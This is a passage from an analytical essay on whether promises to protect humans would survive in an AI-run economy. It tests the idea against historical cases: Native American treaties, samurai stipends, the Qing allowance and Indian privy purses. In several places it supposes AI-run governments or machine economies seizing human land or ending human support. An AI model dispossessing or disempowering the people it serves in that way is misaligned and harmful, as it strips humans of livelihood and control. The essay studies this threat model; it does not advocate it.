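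Duvenaud answers people who would welcome a future that belongs to better beings by saying it would be really surprising if the best world for those beings required humans to die or have a terrible time. He may well be right, but the hazard remains because those in power might believe otherwise.

He also expects moral disputes among humans. If everyone lives on government payments from a fixed budget, each group gains by arguing that some other group's way of life deserves less. He compares these groups to baby birds cheeping for the same food. He concedes that they could instead join together to demand a bigger budget, though that would work only if the government had some reason to listen.

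It is hard to say whether moral views would change faster if technology did. Human minds change slowly, but AI systems could produce new arguments and ideologies much faster than people do. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that practical failure has so far held back people with badly false beliefs. That constraint would weaken if people's survival no longer depended on what they believed.

### When land or energy becomes scarce

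In Duvenaud's scenario, the early years go well because AI makes almost all goods and services cheaper. People may live in luxury apartments for a long time, with little influence but also little pressure on them. Meanwhile, the machine economy keeps doubling. After enough doublings, some basic resource runs short, perhaps land or power (he has no strong view on which), and people have to compete with machines for it.

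By then, ten or a hundred people living on an acre are using land and energy that could support simulations of perhaps millions of other beings. Those beings might seem more sympathetic than the people or morally superior to them. The government, or others in the economy, begin to regard the people as "criminally decadent". The rising value of the land and the new moral view reinforce each other, because keeping the acre looks more selfish as its value to others grows.

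How soon this would happen depends on how fast the economy grows. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) estimates the time until growth hits a physical limit as k/r, where r is the growth rate and k measures how much growth the limit allows. At 1% a year, the economy would need the whole output of the Sun after 3,000 years, and at 15%, after about 200. The paper takes the 15% from the growth of AI infrastructure, and applying that rate to a whole civilisation for two centuries is a big step. But the formula doesn't depend on that step. It implies that scarcity comes after a certain amount of growth, however many years that takes.

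Limits on Earth are much closer. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that humans produce energy equal to roughly 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches the planet. If energy use grew by 3% a year, it would match all of that sunlight after about 310 years. At 30% a year, it would take about 35 years. Waste heat would become a problem long before then. They calculate that fusion plants producing half as much power as the Earth gets from the Sun would warm it by tens of degrees. A machine economy could therefore make the planet unliveable even if it took nobody's land.

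Growth could move into space instead, where solar farms might supply over a billion times as much energy as people use today. That would weaken the motive for taking people's land, though perhaps not quickly enough if building on Earth stayed cheaper for the first few decades.

If Duvenaud is right, the hazard starts low and then jumps. Suppose it is 0.01% a year for 35 years and 5% a year afterwards. A protection would then have a 99.7% chance of surviving the first 35 years but less than a 4% chance of surviving a century. Someone who looked at the record in year 35 would see that the protection had hardly ever been in danger, and would have no reason to expect the jump unless they also looked at the price of land.

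### Whether humans are cheap to keep

The best reply to the scarcity scenario is that a much bigger economy could easily afford to keep its humans. Suppose the economy has an output of 100 and humans take 10, made up of 8 in goods and services and 2 in the yearly rent their land would earn in its best alternative use. Suppose also that the economy and the rent both grow by 30% a year, while humans keep the same land and standard of living.

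| | At the start | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the economy | 100 | 19,005 |
| Goods and services for humans | 8 | 8 |
| Rent forgone on their land | 2 | 380 |
| Total cost of humans | 10 | 388 |
| Share of output | 10% | 2% |

These figures give some support to both sides of the argument. The land is worth 190 times as much to somebody else as it was at the start, yet humans' share of output has fallen to a fifth of its original level. The share stops falling at 2% because the land's value keeps pace with the economy, even though the goods come to cost almost nothing. If land were especially scarce and its rent grew by 35% a year, the share would be about 4% after 20 years and 13% after 50.

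A decision-maker with a little goodwill and a budget to divide would look at the share of output needed to support humans. An AI-run government willing to spend 3% of output on them could not afford to support them at the start, but could after 20 years of growth. Growth would then make people safer even if nobody cared about them more than before.

The owner of a single plot would compare the rent a family offers with the rent a data centre offers. It would make no difference to her that humans as a whole take only 2% of output. A decision-maker who wants to create as many happy minds as possible would also compare uses of the land, for a moral reason instead of a commercial one, and would object to wasting an acre however rich the rest of the economy was.

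A state with a rival would care about its growth rate. If it would otherwise have invested the 2% it spends on humans, its growth might fall from 30% to 29.4% a year. After 20 years its economy would be 9% smaller than that of an equally placed rival that spent nothing on humans, and after a century 37% smaller. A state with a secure lead could ignore this gap, but one in a close race might not be able to. Competition matters here mainly because it takes the choice to be generous away from states that have the resources for it.

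It also matters who owns the land. If people own their acre and others respect their property, the rising price makes them rich, and they could live on the rent from a corner of it. The danger for them is that seizing their land would become 190 times more profitable. If they are tenants on a fixed income, the same price rise pushes them out without anyone breaking the law.

### Whether there will be many periods

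Faster change strengthens the premise that protections face many periods of risk, because it creates more chances of loss in each century. But it could also speed up recovery. If yearly rates of 1% for loss and 5% for recovery both rise tenfold, a group still spends 83% of its time protected, and its average spell without protection falls from 20 years to two. If only the loss rate rises, because recovery has to wait for courts and elections, the share of time protected falls to 33%.

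MacAskill and Moorhouse think good decisions would still depend on slow human brains and institutions, even with superintelligent advisers. They quote Robert F. Kennedy's view that the US government would have taken a far riskier course in the Cuban missile crisis if it had had to decide within 24 hours. But they also hope that AI diplomats could broker agreements that humans couldn't reach. Such agreements might help people recover a lost protection, if those people still had something to bargain with.

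Rapid change may not last, either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes scenarios from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, which considers a stall one of four kinds of scenario plausible by 2030. The OECD compares this to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. Even a temporary burst of change does lasting damage. If the hazard is 1% per year's worth of change, ten years at tenfold speed followed by 90 ordinary ones would cut a protection's chance of lasting the century from 37% to 15%. But the damage is limited, and if the stall came early enough, people would still have jobs and leverage, so the premise of dependence would be false.

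Jedlička thinks society could interrupt the process. He criticises gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming more or less uninterrupted technological progress and a public that resists little. He argues that they include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that holds it back. He expects people to organise once they see what is happening, and points to strikes over AI in the creative industries. Many of the workers under threat are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the English textile workers who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectations of advanced AI become powerful enough to redirect its development.

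This is a fair criticism of any forecast that assumes an uninterrupted path from today to disempowerment. It does less damage to the argument from compounding risk, because that argument begins after people have lost their leverage, including the power to strike. Jedlička gives no probability that resistance would succeed, and he grants that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived. He adds that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order for decades or fix a society's path permanently.

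He also expects countries to follow different paths because their institutions differ, which could help a great deal. If ten countries each had an independent 10% chance of preserving good treatment, the chance that at least one did would be 65%. But competition between countries would make their outcomes less independent, and people elsewhere might not be able to move to a country that preserved good treatment.

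The most serious problem for the premise of many periods is that fast change could end after a limited amount of growth. According to *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, growing from today's energy use to that of an entire galaxy corresponds to a k of about 50, which is about 72 doublings. If each doubling carried a 1% chance of ending a protection, the protection would have a 48% chance of surviving all of them, whether they took 300 years or 5,000. At 5% per doubling, the chance would be 2.5%. Loss would not be certain in either case, because the number of doublings is finite.

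A settled era after the growth would remove only the hazards that come from growth. Resources would still be limited, rivals might still want them, and decision-makers could still be replaced by others with different views. If those hazards stayed above some minimum, a very long era would again contain many periods in which protections could fail, this time spread over ordinary calendar time.

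## Treaties with conquered peoples

The United States made about 370 treaties with Native American nations between 1778 and 1871. Many of these nations could still fight, trade or side with a foreign power when they signed, and the United States promised them land and self-government in exchange for peace or for other land. They later lost most of their military and economic power, while many of the promises remained law. The United States wanted land, as the stronger side does in Duvenaud's scenario. The treaties provide an unusually long record of what happened to written protections once the people they protected could no longer defend them.

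### Land promised for ever

The U.S. Supreme Court's *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020) reviews the treaties of one nation, the Muscogee (Creek). In the Indian Removal Act of 1830, Congress authorised the president to offer eastern tribes new land in the West, which the United States would "forever secure and guaranty" to them. The Creeks gave up all their land east of the Mississippi in 1832, and a treaty of 1833 fixed the borders of their new land in what is now Oklahoma. They also received legal title to it. In 1856 the United States promised that no state or territory would ever include this land. In 1866, after the Creeks had allied with the Confederacy and 33 years after the treaty that fixed their borders, the United States took part of the land for 30 cents an acre and promised that the rest would be theirs for ever.

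The Cherokees lost their homeland faster. They had taken up settled farming and a government modelled on the American one, as US policy encouraged. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled in Worcester v. Georgia that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Georgia ignored the ruling, and President Andrew Jackson continued with removal. In 1835 federal officials signed a treaty with a small Cherokee faction that had no authority to give up the nation's land, and in 1838 troops began driving the Cherokees west. Thousands of people are thought to have died in the removals of this period, including as many as a quarter of the Cherokee Nation, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *In Oklahoma tribal decision, ‘rule of the strong’ falls*.

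The Removal Act passed the House of Representatives by only five votes, so the Cherokees evidently had allies. They also had treaties and a court ruling in their favour. None of this prevented their removal once a president and a neighbouring state both wanted it.

In 1871 Congress stopped making treaties with tribes. It kept the existing treaties in force. It often still asked for a tribe's agreement, but it no longer had to. It did this partly because the House, which has no vote on treaties, resented having to pay for them.

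### Allotment and the Lone Wolf case

From the 1880s Congress pressed tribes to divide the land they held in common into plots owned by individuals. Some supporters of this policy, called allotment, hoped to turn Native Americans into independent farmers. Others may simply have wanted more room for settlers. The government sold much of the land left over after each division, and many people who received plots later sold them or lost them over unpaid taxes. By the usual figures, tribal land shrank from 138 million acres in 1887, when Congress passed the General Allotment Act, to 48 million in 1934, when Congress ended the policy. That is a loss of nearly two-thirds, or about 2.2% a year.

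The Kiowas and Comanches had a safeguard against losing land in this way. Under their treaty of 1867, they could not lose any of their common land unless three-quarters of the adult men signed an agreement to give it up. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), three federal commissioners collected 456 signatures in 1892 for an agreement to sell about two million acres for two million dollars. The government's local agent certified that there were 562 adult men, which would have made 456 signatures enough. But in 1899 the interior secretary told the Senate that a payment roll from 1893 listed 725 men over 18, of whom 639 were at least 21. The commissioners were therefore 87 signatures short if all the men over 18 counted as adults, and 23 short if only those aged 21 or older did.

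The tribes also complained of fraud, saying that interpreters had promised them $2.50 an acre. The Supreme Court Historical Society's *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (2025) describes most of the signatures on the final agreement as counterfeit. It also quotes the head of the commission, David Jerome, telling the tribes that "Congress has full control of you".

In 1899 a council of 571 men asked Congress to reject the agreement. Congress approved a modified version the next year, in a section of an act whose title mentioned only a different reservation, in Idaho. The changes improved the terms a little by setting aside 480,000 acres of grazing land for the tribes to share. In the eight years between the agreement and the act, thousands of settlers moved in illegally and took stone, timber and minerals, according to the Kansas Historical Society's *Kiowa*.

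Lone Wolf, a Kiowa chief, sued and lost. The judges held that Congress could break a treaty with a tribe and that they had to presume Congress had acted in good faith. They said they could not consider the missing signatures or the alleged fraud, and that anyone with a grievance should take it to Congress. They called the forced sale "a mere change in the form of investment" of tribal property.

They reasoned from the tribes' dependence, quoting an earlier decision which held that the tribes' weakness gave rise to "the duty of protection, and with it the power". On this view, a people too weak to look after itself is owed good treatment but cannot insist on any particular promise. The tribes' protection came to depend on the goodwill of a legislature whose voters included the people who wanted their land.

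### How much land was lost

Farrell, Burow and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples*, tried to measure how much land tribes had lost in the United States outside Alaska and Hawaii. They used treaties, court claims, tribal archives and other records to find each tribe's earliest documented location, and noted every county where it had been present. They used census maps of reservations and other recognised tribal areas for the present day. Matching the two gave them 616,157 records.

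Tribes once had a documented presence on about 7 million square kilometres, and now have a recognised presence on about 430,000, a fall of 93.9%. The fall is 98.9% if land that several tribes used is counted once for each tribe. About 42% of the tribes in the data have no recognised land, and none has as much as it used to. Those that still have some hold 2.6% of their historical area on average, and the median is 0.4%.

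The land they have now also tends to be worse. It has nearly two more days a year above 100°F (38°C) and 23% less rain, and is 19% less likely to lie over oil or gas. But it is lower and flatter, which may make it better for farming.

In these figures, a tribe that lived in one corner of a county counts as present in all of it, which makes the historical areas too large, although Farrell and colleagues think that gaps in the records have the opposite effect. The data cover only two points in time, so they can't show when the land was lost or yield a yearly hazard. Tribes also gave up a great deal of land in treaties, under varying amounts of pressure, before the United States had promised them anything, so the 98.9% measures dispossession as a whole. The share of treaty promises that failed could be quite different.

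### How tribal government came back

The Creek government survived partly by luck. Congress abolished its courts in 1898, and the allotment agreement of 1901 provided that the government would end in 1906 unless Congress decided otherwise. Congress kept it going, but let the president replace its chief and limited its council to 30 days of meetings a year. The U.S. Supreme Court suggests in McGirt that some senators had hesitated to dissolve the government because they feared that an old commitment would then give parts of the land to powerful railway companies.

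Federal policy reversed over the next thirty years. Officials became more tolerant of tribal culture in the 1920s, Congress ended allotment in 1934, and in 1936 it allowed the Creeks to adopt a constitution. The judges in McGirt remark that few people in 1900 could have predicted this change.

Native Americans had very little leverage over these decisions. They made up less than half a percent of the population, and although Congress had made all of them citizens in 1924, some states kept them from voting for decades afterwards. So the 1930s provide the best evidence in this case that people in power may restore a protection when nobody can force them to. But the motives were mixed, and many reformers may still have wanted Native Americans to assimilate and given up on allotment only because it was failing to achieve this.

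The improvement didn't last. In 1953 Congress declared that it wanted to end the special legal status of tribes, a policy known as termination, and went on to terminate more than a hundred tribes and bands. The Menominee of Wisconsin lost their status in 1961. Their reservation became a county that struggled to pay for basic services, and lakeside plots went to outsiders. After a campaign by tribal members, Congress restored the tribe in 1973. By then President Richard Nixon had rejected termination. The Klamath of Oregon regained their status in 1986 but did not get their reservation back.

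Federal policy toward the tribes reversed direction three times between 1887 and 1973. Anyone who predicted in 1900 that the tribes would keep declining until nothing was left would have been wrong, as would anyone who thought in 1936 that the danger had passed.

### An old boundary enforced

For more than a century after becoming a state in 1907, Oklahoma acted as if all the reservations inside its borders no longer existed (The Intercept, 2024). Then Jimcy McGirt, a Seminole man whom the state had convicted of serious sexual offences, argued that Oklahoma had no right to try him because his crimes took place on the Creek reservation. The Supreme Court agreed in 2020, by five votes to four. It held that only Congress can end a reservation, that Congress must do so clearly, and that it had never done so for the Creeks. The reservation includes most of the city of Tulsa. Oklahoma's criminal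 appeals court soon applied the same reasoning to several other tribes' reservations.

In practice, the Creeks lost this protection in 1907 and regained only part of it 113 years later. The ruling moved serious criminal cases against Native Americans from state courts to federal and tribal ones. It did not return land to the tribe, and outsiders who had bought plots kept them. The majority also cited Lone Wolf for the rule that Congress may break its own treaties, so Congress could still abolish the reservation.

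The practical effects have still been large. The Choctaw Nation's court caseload has grown by 1,000%, according to KGOU's *6 years post-McGirt ruling, Choctaw court system managing caseload expanded by 1,000%* (2026).

The U.S. Supreme Court began to narrow the *McGirt* ruling within two years. In *Oklahoma v. Castro-Huerta* (2022), it allowed states, alongside the federal government, to prosecute crimes that non-Indians commit against Indians on tribal land. According to the UNC School of Government, the judges were worried about public safety because some defendants had received lighter sentences in federal court or gone free after *McGirt*. This decision was also five to four, and Fletcher argues in *In 5-4 ruling, court dramatically expands the power of states* that it wiped out centuries of practice.

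The next dispute was over state income tax. Alicia Stroble, a Muscogee citizen who lived on the reservation and worked for the tribe, claimed an exemption. Oklahoma's supreme court ruled against her six to three, partly because her home stood on privately owned land, as KJRH's *TAX RULING UPHELD* reports. The court also held that McGirt did not extend to civil law. In April 2026 the US Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal, according to KGOU's *U.S. Supreme Court won't hear 'Stroble' Oklahoma income tax case* (2026). The state's wildlife department has relied on the Stroble ruling to penalise tribal citizens who hunt and fish without state licences.

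Tribes are also contesting this, and a federal judge has let their claims proceed (Law360, *Okla. Tribes' Hunting Rights Suits Can Fire Away, Judge Says*). *U.S. appeals court to hear two major Oklahoma tribal sovereignty cases* (Pablo, 2026) describes two more disputes set for argument in November 2026. One is about whether the Osage Nation still has a reservation, and the other about the Muscogee Nation's authority over citizens of other tribes.

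### What the revival depended on

The written promises mattered because Congress expressly preserved existing treaties when it stopped making new ones in 1871, so lawyers could still ask courts to enforce them in 2020. How judges read them also mattered. *United States–Muscogee (Creek) Nation Treaty* (2020), an analysis in the Harvard Law Review, stresses that the majority in McGirt looked only at the text of treaties and statutes, and ignored what people had later assumed about them. If long practice had counted as evidence, as Oklahoma wanted, a century of ignoring the reservation would have helped to abolish it.

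Treaty text and courts were not enough by themselves, however. The Kiowas' treaty was just as clear in 1903, but the Supreme Court refused to enforce it. The Cherokees won in court in 1832 but still lost their land.

By 2020 the Creeks were much stronger. Their government had an annual budget of over $350 million, more than 2,000 employees, a police force and three hospitals. Their members were citizens who could vote. They had influential allies, such as Tom Cole, a Republican congressman and citizen of the Chickasaw Nation, who submitted a brief supporting them. They could also join a case that a convicted man was bringing for his own reasons.

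In The Wall Street Journal's *Nearly Imposed Anarchy on Oklahoma* (2026), Oklahoma's governor, Kevin Stitt, complains that the tribes spend millions on every election, are the largest advertisers in the state's media, and used McGirt as leverage in negotiations over taxes and tobacco. Stitt is their chief opponent in these disputes and may exaggerate, but a governor probably would not have complained about the tribes' power this way in 1903.

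The old treaties preserved the Creeks' legal claim while they were weak, and the Creeks were able to enforce it in part once they were stronger. A group that remained powerless might have similar treaties and never find a court willing to enforce them.

### Whether conquerors usually take everything

Guive Assadi, who believes AIs would respect human property to keep their own property safe, thinks people infer too much from cases like this one. He told Filan on AXRP that conquest rarely means total expropriation. The Aztec royal family became Spanish nobility, the Mexican city of Tlaxcala kept some of its land, and the rulers of Hyderabad in India kept theirs until 1948, after the British had left.

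Assadi is broadly right that these groups kept property, but they also had something to offer. He explains that the Spanish kept the Aztec royals in place because it made the country easier to run. Tlaxcala had supplied thousands of warriors for the war against the Aztecs, so it was more an ally of Spain than a conquered city. The British never conquered Hyderabad, whose ruler signed an alliance with them in 1798. These examples are also mostly about elites. Ordinary people in Mexico owed the Spanish tribute and labour, and most of the population died in the following century, largely from disease.

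Assadi makes the same point with another story. After conquering northern China, the Mongols supposedly planned to kill the inhabitants and turn their fields into pasture, until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, pointed out that they could tax the farmers instead. If the story is true, the farmers survived because they could produce something the Mongols wanted, so the adviser's argument would not protect people whose work was worth nothing.

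In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi accepts that the United States took much more from Native Americans than most conquerors take, but argues that this wasn't in the country's interest. Jefferson's cheaper plan was to teach the tribes modern farming so that they would need far less land, and then acquire the rest. Assadi told Filan that the tribes might have needed about 10% of their land, and that the sales would have been "semi-coerced". Jackson broke the existing agreements instead, which Assadi blames on racism and on the government's inability to keep settlers out. He argues that this gave other tribes less reason to trust American promises and made the wars against them cost more.

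This is plausible, though Assadi gives no estimate of the extra cost. Removal didn't stop tribes from signing treaties. The Creeks signed again in 1856 and 1866, and the Kiowas and Comanches in 1867, perhaps because they had no better option. Removal could also be bad for the country and still very attractive to the people pushing for it, because settlers in Georgia got Cherokee farmland while soldiers and settlers further west dealt with the distrust later.

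Even if Assadi is right about Jackson, the argument from compounding risk still holds, because it applies even when a protection ends through stupidity or hatred. Assadi's point would lower the risk only if future rulers were more rational than Jackson. Some AIs might be, but we would need evidence for that.

Jefferson's plan would not have made the tribes safe either. Filan pointed out that it still took most of their land, and Assadi agreed that humans might one day end up in a similar position, with something but less than they were owed. The plan also did not rule out a second bargain. If a group keeps 10% of its land in one such bargain and 10% of the remainder in the next, it is left with 1% of its original land.

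The legal history partly supports Filan's point that one seizure makes others more likely. In Lone Wolf, the judges justified breaking the Kiowas' treaty by citing earlier cases in which Congress had overridden treaties, so each breach made the next one easier to defend. But in McGirt, the majority wrote that the number of other promises the government had already broken made no difference.

### Tasmania

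Assadi regards Tasmania as the strongest case against his view. When British settlers arrived in 1803, the island had several thousand inhabitants, who lost all of their land within about thirty years. Settlers killed many of them in a long series of small fights, and the government moved most of the survivors to Flinders Island, where the majority died. Assadi attributes this to the enormous gap in technology, the lack of any shared system of property, and the absence of Tasmanian leaders the British could have negotiated with.

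The last of these claims is doubtful. In 1846 a group of the exiles petitioned Queen Victoria, saying that they had not been taken prisoner but had given up their country under an agreement with the governor, and had kept their side of it. The historian Henry Reynolds takes this as evidence that the war ended in a negotiated settlement. If so, the British did negotiate with the Tasmanians, and then failed to honour an unwritten agreement. Assadi's description of the Tasmanians as "basically extinct" is also misleading, since thousands of people in Tasmania today identify as their descendants. He acknowledges one mixed community but doubts many of the other claims of descent.

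Assadi infers that AIs are most likely to dispossess humans if a powerful society of AIs appears suddenly, and much less likely to do so if AIs develop gradually within the human legal system. The history of the Creeks and Cherokees makes the gradual path less reassuring. Both had dealt with the United States for decades, and the Creeks even held title to their land under American law. This may have helped them, since far more of their institutions survived than in Tasmania, but the United States still took most of their land.

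### Standing risk, recovery and the limits of the comparison

The risk to Native nations was highest during the removals of the 1830s, the decades of allotment and the termination years, with calmer stretches in between. A single figure for yearly risk would describe this history badly, and an estimate based on a calm stretch would have been much too low.

The evidence supports the premise of no recovery less well. The Creeks' reduced boundary was in effect for 41 years, from 1866 to 1907, and then out of effect for 113 years, until 2020. If future periods had the same average lengths, the boundary would be in effect about 27% of the time. That is well above the zero that the premise implies in the long run, though one period of each kind is far too little evidence for a real estimate. Some protections were also much easier to restore than others. Congress could restore a tribe's legal status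 with a vote, and judges could recognise an old boundary without evicting anyone. Land was harder to restore because other people had bought it, built on it and come to depend on it.

These nations were never fully powerless in the sense used in the dependence premise. Some could still wage war well into the 1870s, and their members later served in the US army, voted, went to law school and ran large businesses. They lost so much while they still had some leverage, which is a bad sign for people who would have none. Their recovery is also less encouraging for such people, because much of it came after their leverage had grown.

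Because both sides were human, Native Americans could marry into American society, join it as citizens and appeal to moral ideas that its members already held, as the reformers of the 1930s show. AI-run institutions might be less open to such appeals. But American settlers also wanted to farm the land the tribes lived on. AIs that had no use for farmland, or could get their energy elsewhere, would have less reason to push anyone off it.

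## Former ruling classes that were promised incomes

The Native nations mostly lost land, which settlers wanted. Former ruling classes have more often depended on money that a new government promised them in return for giving up a throne, an army or the right to tax. They are the closest historical match to people living on income from an AI economy, because they no longer do anything the payer needs. The new government gets what it wants at once and then owes money for decades. This creates a commitment problem, meaning that a promise is hard to believe when the promiser will later be free to break it.

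### Samurai stipends

Under the shoguns who ruled Japan from 1603 to 1867, samurai owed their lords military service and received hereditary stipends, mostly in rice. These made up more than half of the spending of the lords' domains, according to Nakamura's *National Unification and Land Reform in the Modernization Process of Japan (2)*. Nobody explicitly promised that the stipends would outlast the shoguns, but the stipends had passed from father to son for generations, and the new imperial government took over the payments when it abolished the domains in 1871.

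The Japanese government soon had little need for the people receiving stipends. In 1873 it introduced conscription, which ended the samurai's monopoly on fighting. Late that year it decided to tax the stipends and offered people with small ones a lump sum, half in cash and half in certificates, to give them up, as the National Archives of Japan's *Sample of Government Certificate for the Stipend (100 Yen)* explains. It later extended the offer to larger stipends, and about a third of recipients took it. Nakamura says many of them spent the money on living costs and were soon poor.

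In 1876 the government made everyone else exchange their stipends for bonds worth five to 14 years' income. It argued that it no longer had grounds to pay the stipends because the tie between lords and retainers had dissolved in 1867. It also badly needed the money. Nakamura puts the cost of the stipends at about a third of government revenue, and according to Samurai Archives, an online encyclopedia, it had been as much as half a few years earlier.

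More than 313,000 people received bonds, with a total face value nearly three times the government's working budget. Most were low-ranking samurai whose bonds averaged 415 yen and earned about 8 sen a day in interest, when a labourer earned 24 sen a day. Samurai in the Satsuma region rebelled in 1877, and the government took eight months to defeat them. Inflation after the war pushed down the price of the bonds, and many samurai sold theirs. By 1882 or 1883, samurai held only 18% of the bonds originally issued in the prefectures that Nakamura has figures for.

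He estimates that the bonds and buyouts together yielded about 42% of what the stipends had been worth in 1869. Well over half of this loss came before the central government took over the payments, as one domain after another cut stipends. The shogun's retainers, who were on the losing side, lost even more, as the government had cut their stipends by more than 80% by 1870.

The former lords did much better. When they handed over their domains in 1869, they were given a tenth of the domain's revenue as personal income, which for many was a rise. In 1876 the 519 biggest recipients, most of them former lords, got bonds worth about 60,500 yen each on average. A group of nobles pooled their bonds to set up a bank, which lent most of its money to the government and paid dividends of 10% to 12% a year. Nakamura describes it as an organisation for protecting the nobles' property rather than a bank.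 The 67 richest recipients had some of the highest incomes in Japan until the Meiji era ended in 1912.

The people who had something to hand over got a good price for it. Those with large bonds could live on the interest and keep the capital, while ordinary samurai had to sell their bonds to buy food.

### The allowance of the last Chinese emperor

In February 1912 the Qing court agreed that the six-year-old emperor, Puyi, would abdicate in favour of a republic. In return the republic promised him four million taels of silver a year, the title of emperor and protection of his private property. It also promised to maintain his family's temples and tombs "in perpetuity". Exploring Chinese History's *The Articles of Favorable Treatment* reproduces the terms. Some republicans thought them far too generous, but the historian Edward Rhoads explains in *Manchus and Han* that the revolutionaries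 wanted to avoid a long war.

On paper, the allowance was about 1% of the national budget, but the treasury was often nearly empty. Rhoads finds that the republic paid much, but not all, of what it owed. In 1913 it set aside part of a foreign loan for the court, including about $2.8 million for six months of expenses and $4.6 million to finish the previous emperor's tomb. A payment of $700,000 in November 1915 covered less than a fifth of that year's allowance.

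In May 1914 President Yuan Shikai had a clause added to the constitution saying that the terms "would be effective forever without change". He changed them that December, requiring the court to use the republic's calendar in public documents and stop granting honours to officials. Yuan also let most of the old Palace Guard leave Beijing to join its commander, who was turning it into his personal army. The court had little left to bargain with, although it could still help Yuan, for example by endorsing his attempt to make himself emperor in 1915.

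The terms stayed in force after that attempt, and even after a general briefly restored Puyi in 1917. In October 1924 another general, Feng Yuxiang, seized Beijing, and in early November he sent troops to evict Puyi from the palace. The new government abolished Puyi's title and cut the allowance to $500,000 a year, and he seems to have received little or none of it. In 1928 soldiers robbed two of the imperial tombs that the republic had promised to guard.

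The promise of four million taels a year for ever therefore lasted less than 13 years. It depended on a few powerful men who had served the dynasty and still had some regard for it. When a man without that regard took the city, he ended the arrangement within two weeks.

### The Indian princes' privy purses

When India became independent in 1947, more than 500 princes still ruled about two-fifths of its territory. Most of them joined India and then gave up their states in exchange for an annual payment, the privy purse. The largest purses ran to millions of rupees a year, while the ruler of tiny Katodia got 192 rupees. The 1950 Constitution of India guaranteed the payments in its article on *Privy purse sums of Rulers*. They were free of income tax and came out of the Consolidated Fund, the government's main account, so they did not depend on an annual vote.

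This was about as strong as a written promise can be, and it was becoming cheaper to keep. The purses cost a little over 1% of central government revenue in 1950 but roughly 0.2% by 1970, because the state had grown, the sums were fixed in rupees and heirs often received less than their fathers.

Indira Gandhi's government nevertheless decided to end the privy purses. In September 1970 an amendment to abolish them passed the lower house but fell a fraction of a vote short of the necessary two-thirds in the upper house. The president then issued an order withdrawing recognition from all the princes, which would have stopped the payments without an amendment. Several princes went to the Supreme Court and won, as GKToday's *Privy purse in India* recounts. Gandhi called an early election, won by a landslide and tried again.

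The second amendment passed in December 1971. Its official statement of reasons, in *The Constitution (Twenty-sixth Amendment) Act, 1971* (1971), calls the purses and privileges "unrelated to any current functions and social purposes" and incompatible with an equal society. The Rajya Sabha's *Constitution (Twenty-sixth Amendment) Bill, 1971* (1971) records the upper house's debate, in which one supporter, T. Chengalvaroyan, recalled that Parliament had given itself the power to amend the constitution just one session earlier.

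The former ruler of Kurundwad later asked the Supreme Court of India to strike the amendment down, but lost in 1993. According to the text of the judgment on LatestLaws, the petitioners argued that the amendment violated the basic structure of the constitution, and they also asked for the unpaid money.

Duvenaud worries that humans in a machine economy would come to be seen as an indecent luxury, and the Indian case shows that this can happen to a group that costs almost nothing. The government argued that the princes served no purpose, not that it couldn't afford them, and the same argument would be equally true of people who live on the output of machines. But the princes weren't powerless, and this may have hurt them. Several sat in Parliament for opposition parties, so Gandhi had a political motive as well as a moral one for cutting off their money.

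They did keep most of their private property. Some turned their palaces into hotels, and a number of their families still hold high political office.

### Princes who kept their property

German princes lost their thrones in the revolution of November 1918, but most of the new state governments did not confiscate their property outright. The 1919 constitution protected property, and when the princes sued, conservative judges often ruled for them. These rulings were provocative because inflation had just wiped out ordinary people's savings. In 1926 the Communists and Social Democrats forced a referendum on taking the princes' property without compensation.

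About 14.5 million people voted for expropriation and fewer than 600,000 against. The proposal still failed, because President Hindenburg had insisted that it changed the constitution and so needed the support of half of all eligible voters, about 20 million. Most opponents stayed at home. The churches, the conservative parties and farmers' organisations had campaigned against the proposal, partly because they feared for their own property. That autumn Prussia settled with its former royal family, which kept most of the disputed land and received 15 million marks.

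Courts sided with the princes, and millions of property owners saw an attack on princes as a threat to themselves. The princes also held forests, farms, castles and shares in many places, so no single measure was likely to take everything. None of this helped in eastern Germany after 1945, where the Soviet authorities seized all estates of more than 100 hectares. Families with land in the west kept it, and some are still very rich. After reunification in 1990, Germany let the seizures stand, though it returned some works of art and paid limited compensation.

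In 1760 Britain's George III gave up the income from the Crown's lands in exchange for a fixed annual payment from Parliament. Every monarch since has renewed some version of this arrangement, and Parliament has changed the terms several times. The payment was about £130 million in 2025–26, or roughly 0.01% of government spending. Duvenaud asked Wiblin how kings who once owned everything had become figureheads who keep only a very small surplus, but the royal family has kept that surplus for 266 years.

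| | Rough share of the state's budget | How long the payments lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Samurai stipends | A third | 5 years after the central government took them over |
| Qing allowance | 1% | 13 years |
| Indian privy purses | 1%, falling to 0.2% | 22 years |
| British royal payments | 0.01% today | 266 years so far |

The less a promise cost, the longer it lasted, but there are only four cases and they differ in many other ways. For example, the British monarchy, which has been paid the longest, has kept some leverage. It is popular with voters, and if Parliament stopped paying, a new monarch could in principle ask for the Crown's lands back. Parliament could pass a law to prevent that, but the law would face strong opposition.

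Property also lasted better than payments. A government can stop a payment by doing nothing, but it has to act to seize a forest, and other forest owners will notice. This suggests that people in an AI economy would be safer owning shares or land than receiving a government income. How much safer would depend on who the other owners were. The German princes had millions of small farmers on their side. If AIs or firms run by AIs owned most property, humans would need those owners to see an attack on human property as a threat to their own.

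### What happened to the British aristocracy

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, disputes the view that humans will do well from AI because they will own the capital. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), he compares humanity to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats controlled politics and owned almost all the capital, and the new industries needed huge investments. Yet within 100 to 200 years they were at best a minor force, even in countries that had no violent revolution.

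Duvenaud made the same comparison when he told Wiblin that the English aristocracy knew the entrepreneurs and could see what was happening, but mostly didn't share in the new wealth. As far as he understood, the aristocracy ended up "a little bit poorer in absolute terms". Millidge, however, says in a footnote that many aristocrats' descendants are probably no worse off than they would have been without industrialization, and that a minor rich person with a country house today is likely to live better than a powerful lord did centuries ago.

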